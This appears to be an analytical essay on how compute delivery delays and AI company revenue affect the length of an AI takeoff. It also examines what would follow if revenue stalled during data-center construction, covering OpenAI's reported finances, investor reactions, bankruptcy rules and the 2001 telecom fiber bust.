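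However, nearly all of that growth can come from earlier orders. The table shows the equation's results for two cases in which developers change their orders on the first day of the takeoff. In the first, they stop ordering, so compute stops growing once the pipeline is empty. In the second, they order far more, and once the new orders start to arrive, compute doubles every three months instead of every six.

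| Takeoff with normal orders | Total delay | If orders stop | If orders surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 6 months | 23 months | 16 months |
| 18 months | 12 months | 19 months | 17 months |
| 18 months | 24 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| 36 months | 12 months | 64 months | 29 months |
| 36 months | 24 months | 41 months | 34 months |

With an 18-month takeoff and a delay of a year or more, ordering far more compute instead of none changes the length of the takeoff by at most two months. One reason is that research speed rises only with the square root of compute. Another is that much of the progress comes late. AI takes about 15 months to get halfway to its final capability and three more to get the rest of the way. Gan's numbers describe a scenario and aren't estimates, but the result would hold for most takeoffs that finish soon after the first new orders arrive.

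A single developer that rents chips that are already running, as Anthropic did from SpaceX, may have a shorter delay than the six months in the first row.

Developers can also change how they use the compute they have. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, as quoted by Cunningham and colleagues. A company gives up revenue when it moves chips from serving customers to research, so during a short takeoff, higher revenue could mean less research.

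Under this argument, revenue from one to three years earlier still affects a short takeoff. If a takeoff began in 2027, the strong sales of 2025 and 2026 would already have helped determine how much compute was available.

### Longer takeoffs

A three-year takeoff leaves time for newly ordered computing capacity to arrive. With a one-year delay, the table's three-year takeoff lasts between 29 and 64 months, depending on what developers order once it begins. A model with a fixed compute schedule can't show that range.

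*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a "compute feedback loop" in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which makes AI better still. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in late August. With a two-year delay between revenue and new compute, this increase will affect the compute available from 2028, and the loop could run twice in a five-year takeoff.

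Cunningham and colleagues give a reason to think that this could decide whether progress accelerates at all. They ask when AI becomes good enough at AI research to keep its own progress accelerating, without any growth in staff or compute. The answer depends on three numbers multiplied together:

strength of loop = return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability

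Progress accelerates on its own if the strength of the loop, the product of three numbers, is greater than one. The first number is estimated at about 1 and the third at about 6.5. The second is the increase in research productivity from each extra point of AI capability on Epoch AI's index, and it would have to be at least 15%. A rough estimate for the period since coding agents arrived is 9%, although it has been rising. At 9%, the strength of the loop is about 0.6.

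When revenue can also buy compute, its loops add to that total and would need to supply the missing 0.4. On the same numbers, each extra point of capability would have to increase a company's budget by about 6%, or somewhat less if the company also spends the money on experiments. That seems like a small increase, but Cunningham and colleagues found little evidence on how budgets respond to capability, since AI companies have relied more on investors' expectations than on current revenue for funding.

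Their model has no delivery delay. Adding a fixed delay wouldn't change whether the total exceeds one, because growth can still accelerate, as the K^1.5 example in the previous section showed. But it would change how soon the acceleration starts. Cunningham and colleagues leave the revenue loops out of their calibration partly because they expect these loops to be slower. Omitting them is reasonable for the next year or two, but much less so for 2030.

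Forecast length matters in the same way in Gan's paper on agreements, which models two countries that stop improving AI while their compute keeps doubling every six months. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumes development could catch up. The country that is behind would need 12 months to reach the frontier at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months after two years. In Gan's main example, neither country has enough reason to keep the agreement after 18.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts 31.8 months.

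Gan's assumption is plausible for the first year or two, since the chips would already be on order. It is doubtful for the whole five-year pause that the AI Futures Project has proposed, because developers who can't release better models may earn less than they expected and order fewer chips. You and Bye expect revenue to keep growing for a while even if models stop improving, as more customers adopt the existing ones, but that might not support fourfold growth in compute. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead, it would take about 29 months, rather than the 19 in the main example, to reach the same level, and the agreement should last correspondingly longer.

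### Kaplan on algorithms and compute

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. This gave forecasters another reason to worry less about deliveries of new computing capacity. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many had used far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

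Training a model with 10^26 operations would take two months on about 65,000 H100 chips running at 30% of their maximum speed. Those chips would be less than 4% of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025, so a company of that size wouldn't need to wait for its next data center to train such a model.

Kaplan's statement goes somewhat further than most outside estimates. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* finds that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. Other estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues range from a low of 1.5 times for small training runs, or 2.5 times for the largest, to a high of ten times. The industry's training compute has itself grown four to five times a year. If the two gains multiply, algorithms account for about 38% of the growth in effective compute at 2.5 times a year, 54% at Epoch AI's six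 times and 60% at ten times. "Dominated" would be a fair description if Anthropic's training runs have grown more slowly than the industry's, as its figures suggest.

Some algorithmic gains also depend on having more compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one technique makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A developer with no new compute would miss part of that gain. Davidson still thinks this does little to weaken the case for a takeoff driven by software, because AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and their training runs don't grow much in that time.

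Kaplan's statement supports leaving the revenue loop out of models of a takeoff lasting a year or two, since developers can use better algorithms on the chips they already have. It is much weaker evidence about longer takeoffs, because it doesn't establish what produced the better algorithms. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A late data center slows software progress too if better algorithms come mainly from large experiments, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, but much less if they come mainly from researchers, human or AI.

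Past growth can't separate the effects of research staff and compute on AI progress, because both have grown roughly two- to threefold a year or more. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which an AI company gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

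## What happens if revenue stalls during construction

A company that orders compute two years ahead still has two years' worth of orders on the way when its revenue stops growing. Under most of the contracts described earlier, it has to pay for them when they arrive, so its compute and its bills keep growing.

### Ninefold compute on flat revenue

Suppose a company's compute triples every year, each order takes two years to arrive, and compute costs half of revenue. Revenue then stops growing, and the company stops ordering the same day. The pipeline still takes its compute from 1 unit to 3 after one year and 9 after two. If a unit costs the same as before, then for the first two years

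bill ÷ revenue = 0.5 × 3^t

where t is the time in years since revenue went flat. The bill passes revenue after about seven and a half months and reaches 4.5 times revenue after two years.

The company may be able to cancel some of its orders. If it cancels half of each delivery, compute grows only fivefold and the bill reaches 2.5 times revenue.

| Time since revenue went flat | Compute, nothing cancelled | Bill ÷ revenue | Compute, half the additions cancelled | Bill ÷ revenue |
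|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 year | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 2 years | 9 | 4.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 3 years | 9 | 4.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

Over the first two years, the company that cancels nothing spends 3.6 years' worth of revenue on compute and earns only two. That leaves a shortfall of 1.6 years' revenue, before it pays any staff. If it cancels half the additions, the shortfall is only 0.3. That difference could decide whether the company reaches the third year. In the third year, though, even the company that cancelled half has a compute bill of 2.5 times its revenue. To keep that bill within its revenue, it would have had to cancel seven eighths of the additions.

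The bill grows more slowly if compute gets cheaper. It rises about fivefold, to 2.5 times revenue, if the ninefold growth above is measured in H100-equivalents, efficiency improves as fast as it did in OpenAI's fleet from 2023 to 2025, and a gigawatt costs the same as before. If the growth is measured in gigawatts, the bill is still 4.5 times revenue.

The example also assumes that the company recognizes the stall on its first day, which no company would do. If it keeps ordering for six months before it is sure, it ends up with 15.6 times its original compute and a bill of 7.8 times its revenue.

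### The gap after the second year

No new compute arrives after the second year unless the company has started ordering again. Suppose the stall lasts one year and demand then resumes tripling. The table measures demand as the compute needed to serve it at the original ratio of compute to revenue.

| Years since revenue went flat | Demand | Compute if orders resume with demand | Compute if the company waits |
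|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 27 | 27 | 9 |
| 5 | 81 | 81 | 9 |

In the third column, the company correctly forecasts the recovery and starts ordering again after one year. It receives no new computing capacity between the second and third years, then continues on its old path one year late.

In the last column, the company or its lenders wait until compute again costs only half of revenue. That happens in the third year, so the next chips arrive in the fifth. A one-year stall in revenue leads to three years without new compute, and by the end the company has a ninth of the compute it could use. Lenders who have just been through a bad year seem more likely to wait like this than to finance a recovery they can't yet see.

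The first orders after a stall might be filled in less than two years. Dylan Patel pointed out that a growing industry puts up next year's buildings this year and buys turbines for the year after that. A stall would leave some of these buildings finished and powered but empty, and chip factories would have room for new orders. A buyer could then have chips running in perhaps a year. But larger orders could take longer than before if ASML, Zeiss and the memory makers had cancelled their expansions during the stall.

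### OpenAI's two flat months

OpenAI's revenue may be starting to stall. Its annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). These figures, which come from anonymous sources who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, imply a target of about $62 billion.

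Revenue had grown 50% between the second and third quarters, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Two more months at that pace would have brought annualized revenue to about $66 billion, so the target allowed only a slight slowdown. The Journal's sources blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2, and customers who hadn't increased their spending.

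OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing", that its advertising business was expanding fast and that annualized revenue from enterprise customers had doubled in the third quarter. That quarter ended before the two flat months began, so the doubling doesn't contradict the report.

Two months is still too short a period to establish a stall. Revenue in this industry comes in jumps, as Anthropic's did in 2026, and customers who disliked one model may return for the next. The numbers are also rough. If "roughly $50 billion" means $48 billion at the end of September and $52 billion at the end of November, revenue was growing about 1.6-fold a year, which is slow for OpenAI but not flat.

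Annualized revenue is an unreliable measure. In October, Mills (2026) put OpenAI's figure at $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. That $20 billion correction was larger than the shortfall now in question. OpenAI wouldn't tell Forlini how it calculates annualized revenue. Landymore writes that the company adds subscription income to a projection of how much customers will use its products, so the total can change when the projection does.

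### What OpenAI has planned to spend

In February 2026, OpenAI told investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. By July the figure had risen to $750 billion, according to Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. A presentation from the same month listed $856 billion for compute and infrastructure from 2026 through 2030, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Stan cautions that the $856 billion may include infrastructure that the $600 billion left out.

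Some of this is only planned, and OpenAI could still change it. AIStockWire totaled the contracts that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Subtracting Anthropic's part leaves roughly $725 billion for OpenAI, which is a better measure of what it has promised.

About $50 billion of the $856 billion is for 2026. If OpenAI spends the rest evenly, it will pay about $200 billion a year from 2027 to 2030, which is four times its present annualized revenue. That multiple is close to the 4.5 in the example. But OpenAI starts from a worse position, because its compute already costs more than the roughly $36 billion of revenue it expected for the whole year.

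The July presentation projects revenue of $350 billion in 2030, which requires growth of about 1.8-fold a year. Even with that growth, OpenAI expected to use up $278 billion of cash by the end of 2030, down from the $305 billion it expected in May. Stan explains that this figure fell while planned spending rose because partners pay for much of the construction. The figure therefore leaves out what those partners could lose.

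A source told Forlini that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, and the company reportedly expects to use up $45 billion in 2026. If all $130 billion is available cash, and the remaining $233 billion of planned losses is spread evenly over four years, the money would last a little over two years without new funding. If revenue also stays at $50 billion instead of growing smoothly toward $350 billion, and OpenAI cuts no spending, the money would run out around the middle of 2028.

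OpenAI has time to recover from a bad half-year, but it has less access to new money than it did. In February it raised $110 billion, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). In December it was struggling to raise $20 billion, even after lowering both the amount and its asking valuation. It made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter, according to Landymore, although Dylan Patel had said in August that people thought it might turn a profit that quarter.

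### How investors reacted

Shares in OpenAI's suppliers and backers fell on December 4, after the Journal published its report. By early afternoon in New York, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had fallen 11.8% and Broadcom 7.8%. SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, had swung from a 15% gain to a 7% loss in Tokyo, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026). Oracle, which is developing several data centers for OpenAI, fell to its lowest price in more than three years, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026).

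Anthropic's shares were down only 1%, after briefly reaching their highest price since the company went public. Investors seem to have worried more about who would pay OpenAI's bills than about overall demand for AI. Broadcom's fall is harder to explain this way, because Anthropic is one of its most important customers.

Nvidia fell 7.6% that day, but nobody can say how much of the drop was due to OpenAI, because other news moved prices too. Investors had learned that Nvidia would probably delay a quarterly filing, its chief executive had testified before the Senate the day before, and the United States had unexpectedly lost jobs in November.

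### Who can stop paying

An AI company whose revenue stalls can give up short-term compute, decline options it hasn't yet exercised, and sometimes cancel capacity that arrives late. For its remaining commitments, it has to pay, persuade its suppliers to accept less, or default.

Non-cancellable commitments bind a company only while it can pay. In a US bankruptcy, a company can ask the court to let it reject contracts it no longer wants. The supplier then joins the other creditors with a claim for damages. For a building lease, the law generally limits the claim for future rent to the greater of one year's rent or the rent for 15% of the remaining term, up to three years. A landlord with ten years left on a lease could claim about a year and a half of rent, and might collect only part of it.

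Suppliers therefore have good reason to renegotiate before going to court. A cloud company that expects to recover 30 cents on the dollar there is better off accepting half the rent, or the full rent two years late. Such negotiated cuts are probably a more realistic way to reach the "half cancelled" column than any exit clause.

Shareholders lose first. OpenAI's shareholders include some of its suppliers. Of the $110 billion OpenAI raised in February, Amazon provided $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank provided $30 billion each. The companies that gave backstops lose next, then the lenders and developers, in an order that depends on each contract.

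In August, Nvidia agreed to spend as much as $105 billion to support a campus in Pike County, Ohio, that OpenAI will lease, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). The agreement covers up to about 8 gigawatts, but the first 0.8 gigawatts should open only by 2028, about when the cash calculated above would run out. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia could lose its $30 billion investment in the company, much of the money it committed to the campus, and one of its largest customers.

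Nvidia could survive a $105 billion loss in a normal year, since that is about four months of operating profit at its latest rate. But if OpenAI can't pay, Nvidia may also be selling fewer chips to everyone that year. Bankers call this wrong-way risk, meaning that a guarantor is likely to be weakest when the guarantee comes due.

In its Financial Stability Report in late November 2026, the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that this makes trouble in one area more likely to spread, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank also said share prices were "stretched" on some measures, despite recent falls, and depended on AI companies making the profits investors expect.

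The warning describes how losses would spread if revenue stalled, but doesn't predict a stall. OpenAI's finances are a fair example of what "circular" means. Nearly three quarters of the money it raised in February came from Amazon and Nvidia, which also sell it compute. The same dollar can count first as an investment in OpenAI and later as revenue for the investor, so adding up the sector's sales may overstate how much money comes from customers.

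In January, Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that data centers were busy and could pay for themselves quickly at current prices. But they thought uncertain demand and the need to replace equipment so often could still cause wider economic trouble over the medium term.

Their accounting also suggests that if orders collapsed, a large part of the lost production would be in Asia. Much of the hardware in American data centers comes from abroad, so the building boom has added less to US output than the spending totals imply, and a collapse should subtract less too. On December 4, South Korea's main share index fell 5%, while the S&P 500 fell 1.5%.

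### One company's chips, or everyone's

If only one company's revenue stalls, its competitors will probably take its chips. Dylan Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take 40% to 50% of the compute the world adds in 2027. If they split that evenly and OpenAI then gave up its half, 10 to 12.5 gigawatts would need another user. Anthropic was still paying extra for short-term compute in the third quarter, so it would probably want much of that capacity, though perhaps no single buyer could use it all at once.

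A competitor that takes over chips that are already running avoids most of the total delay. The stalled company also benefits if its contracts let it sublet. In the example, it has 9 units of compute after two years and needs only the original unit. If it rents out the other 8 at the price it pays, its net bill falls back to half of revenue. If it gets half that price, its net bill is 2.5 times revenue, the same as if it had cancelled half the additions.

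In an industry-wide stall, everyone has spare chips and the rental price falls. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of capacity costs a cloud company $8.5 billion a year. All but about $0.7 billion of that is for equipment and buildings the company has already bought. As long as rent covers the remaining $0.7 billion, which is mostly for electricity, the company loses less by running the chips than by switching them off. Rents could therefore fall by about 90% before working chips went idle.

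Rents might not fall that far. According to Dylan Patel, anyone can now rent a rack for the equivalent of $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt a year, run a freely available Chinese model on it and make a profit. Many small companies would do this if rents dropped. But their profit depends on what users pay for AI, and that price would probably fall too in an industry-wide stall.

If revenue stalled, most idle equipment would be only partly installed, such as chips without power or buildings without chips. Most developers borrow against a signed contract, so new construction would stop soon after customers stopped signing. SpaceX and Meta are exceptions because they build with their own money or credit before they have a customer. They would have finished data centers and no tenant obliged to pay.

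A fall in rental prices would also be one of the first signs of an industry-wide stall. Cloud companies publish hourly prices for AI chips, and Carpinelli and colleagues note that this makes supply and demand easier to follow. If OpenAI's revenue fell while rents kept rising, that would suggest its customers had gone elsewhere.

### The fiber built before 2001

The telecom bust of 2001 is the closest recent precedent. In the late 1990s, telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay tens of millions of miles of optical fiber in the United States. WorldCom, one of the largest, claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T's research labs, found that traffic was roughly doubling every year. A network built for WorldCom's growth rate would be about 40 times too large after two years, by the formula given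 earlier for forecasting errors.

By most estimates, less than 5% of the fiber carried any traffic when the boom ended. New equipment had made the surplus worse by letting each strand carry many times more data. Wholesale prices on busy routes fell by roughly 90% within a few years. Global Crossing, which had spent more than $10 billion on a worldwide network, went bankrupt in January 2002, and a Singaporean company later bought about 61% of it for $250 million.

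Suppliers also lent to their customers during the telecom boom of the late 1990s. By 2000, the equipment maker Lucent had promised about $8 billion of customer financing, close to a quarter of its yearly sales. Nvidia's support for the Ohio campus alone could reach about a quarter of its revenue for the current fiscal year, though Nvidia is far more profitable than Lucent was.

Traffic kept growing throughout the bust. The carriers failed because prices fell faster than traffic grew, while their debts stayed the same. AI companies could run into the same problem. If they halved their prices every year while usage doubled, their revenue would stay flat.

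The fiber stayed in the ground, and companies later put it to use. Google was buying unused fiber by 2005, and streaming video eventually used much of the surplus. A strand of fiber works for decades, and its owner can increase its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end.

Chips lose their value much sooner. Suppose each generation does four times as much work per watt as the last, which is the middle of Dylan Patel's range. Suppose also that a gigawatt of new chips still costs $8.5 billion a year. Work that once needed a gigawatt of old chips then costs about $2.1 billion a year on new ones. The old chips cost only $0.7 billion a year to keep running, so they are still worth using. After another generation, the same work costs about $0.5 billion a year on new chips, which is less than the cost of running the old ones, so it makes sense to switch the old ones off. Where power is scarce,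 replacing them even earlier makes sense, because they use electricity that better chips could use.

Anyone who buys chips cheaply after a bust therefore has only a few years to use them, whereas Google could hold its fiber until video needed it. Buildings and power connections are more like fiber. They account for about a third of a data center's cost, and a later boom could use them.

### AI progress during a stall

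For the first two years, a stall may leave researchers with more compute than continued growth would. Dylan Patel estimates that about 40% of compute usually goes to customers and 60% to research and training. If revenue stalls because usage stops growing, customers need no more compute than before, so every new chip can go to research, as in Amodei's toy model. The table applies this to the company in the example, which starts with 1 unit of compute in total.

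| Years since revenue went flat | Research compute without a stall | Stall, nothing cancelled | Stall, half the additions cancelled | Stall, compute bill held at its old level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 8.6 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 16.2 | 8.6 | 4.6 | 0.6 |

If the company takes everything it ordered, its researchers have more compute for about 2.4 years than they would have had without a stall. Even if it cancels half, they are only 15% short after two years. Falling prices would leave researchers with somewhat less compute. If usage doubled every year while prices halved, customers would need 1.6 units in the second year, and research would get 7.4 instead of 8.6.

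If nobody will pay for more than the company could already afford, research compute stops growing at once, as the last column shows. The range from 0.6 to 8.6 after two years depends almost entirely on how long investors and suppliers will finance a company whose bills exceed its revenue. OpenAI's $130 billion could pay for a good deal of research, but a company with little cash would be in the position the last column shows within months.

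Creditors have little reason to favor research. A bankrupt company's chips would go to whoever paid the most rent, and if a lender that was releasing money in stages stopped doing so, less new capacity would be built. Even a solvent company might decide it needed cash more than experiments. If it could rent out a gigawatt for $10 billion a year, each gigawatt it kept for research would cost it that much in lost income. In an industry-wide stall, rents would be low, so keeping the chips would cost less, but the company would also find it harder to raise money.

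Developers would probably keep training new models even if revenue stalled. Dylan Patel said that Anthropic used less than 200 megawatts for about two months for the main training run of Mythos, one of its most capable models. At Amodei's prices for compute, that costs between $330 million and $500 million. A company with tens of billions of dollars of revenue could afford it even in serious trouble. Developers would cut experiments much more, because experiments use about half of their compute, far more than final training runs do.

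One company's stall would have a small effect on the industry's progress if competitors took over its chips and hired its researchers. It might even speed up the leading company's progress. An industry-wide stall would be more serious, but its effect would be delayed. If revenue stopped growing everywhere in early 2027 and companies kept paying for what they had ordered, compute would keep growing until about early 2029. Capability could easily keep improving for a year or more, partly because better algorithms can run on chips already installed.

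A short takeoff could finish in that time. In the earlier calculation with Gan's equations, ending all new orders barely lengthened an 18-month takeoff. But that calculation assumed developers would still receive and run everything already on order. If they went bankrupt halfway through, fewer chips would be available, and the takeoff would last longer than calculated.

The extra research compute could also end the stall by producing a much better model, which might lead customers to spend more again before the money ran out. Amodei's reason for caution also applies here, since the research has to raise revenue before the bills fall due.

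Revenue might also stall while AI capability is rising quickly. In August, Dylan Patel said that developers were holding back their best models for safety reasons and that this could stop revenue per megawatt from growing. A forecaster who looked only at sales would then wrongly conclude that AI had stopped improving.

The harder period for AI progress would begin once the capacity already under construction was finished and compute stopped growing. In models that tie progress to compute, such as the one by Whitfill and colleagues, progress would then slow sharply. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) considers it plausible that progress could slow or plateau before 2030, for example because of shortages of data or energy. A lack of money could have the same effect, with a delay of up to two years.

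Replacing worn-out chips would add to the problem later. In the example, two thirds of the compute the company has after two years arrived in the second year. If chips last five years, that two thirds would wear out during the seventh year. If the company still couldn't afford new chips by then, it would lose most of its compute within a year.
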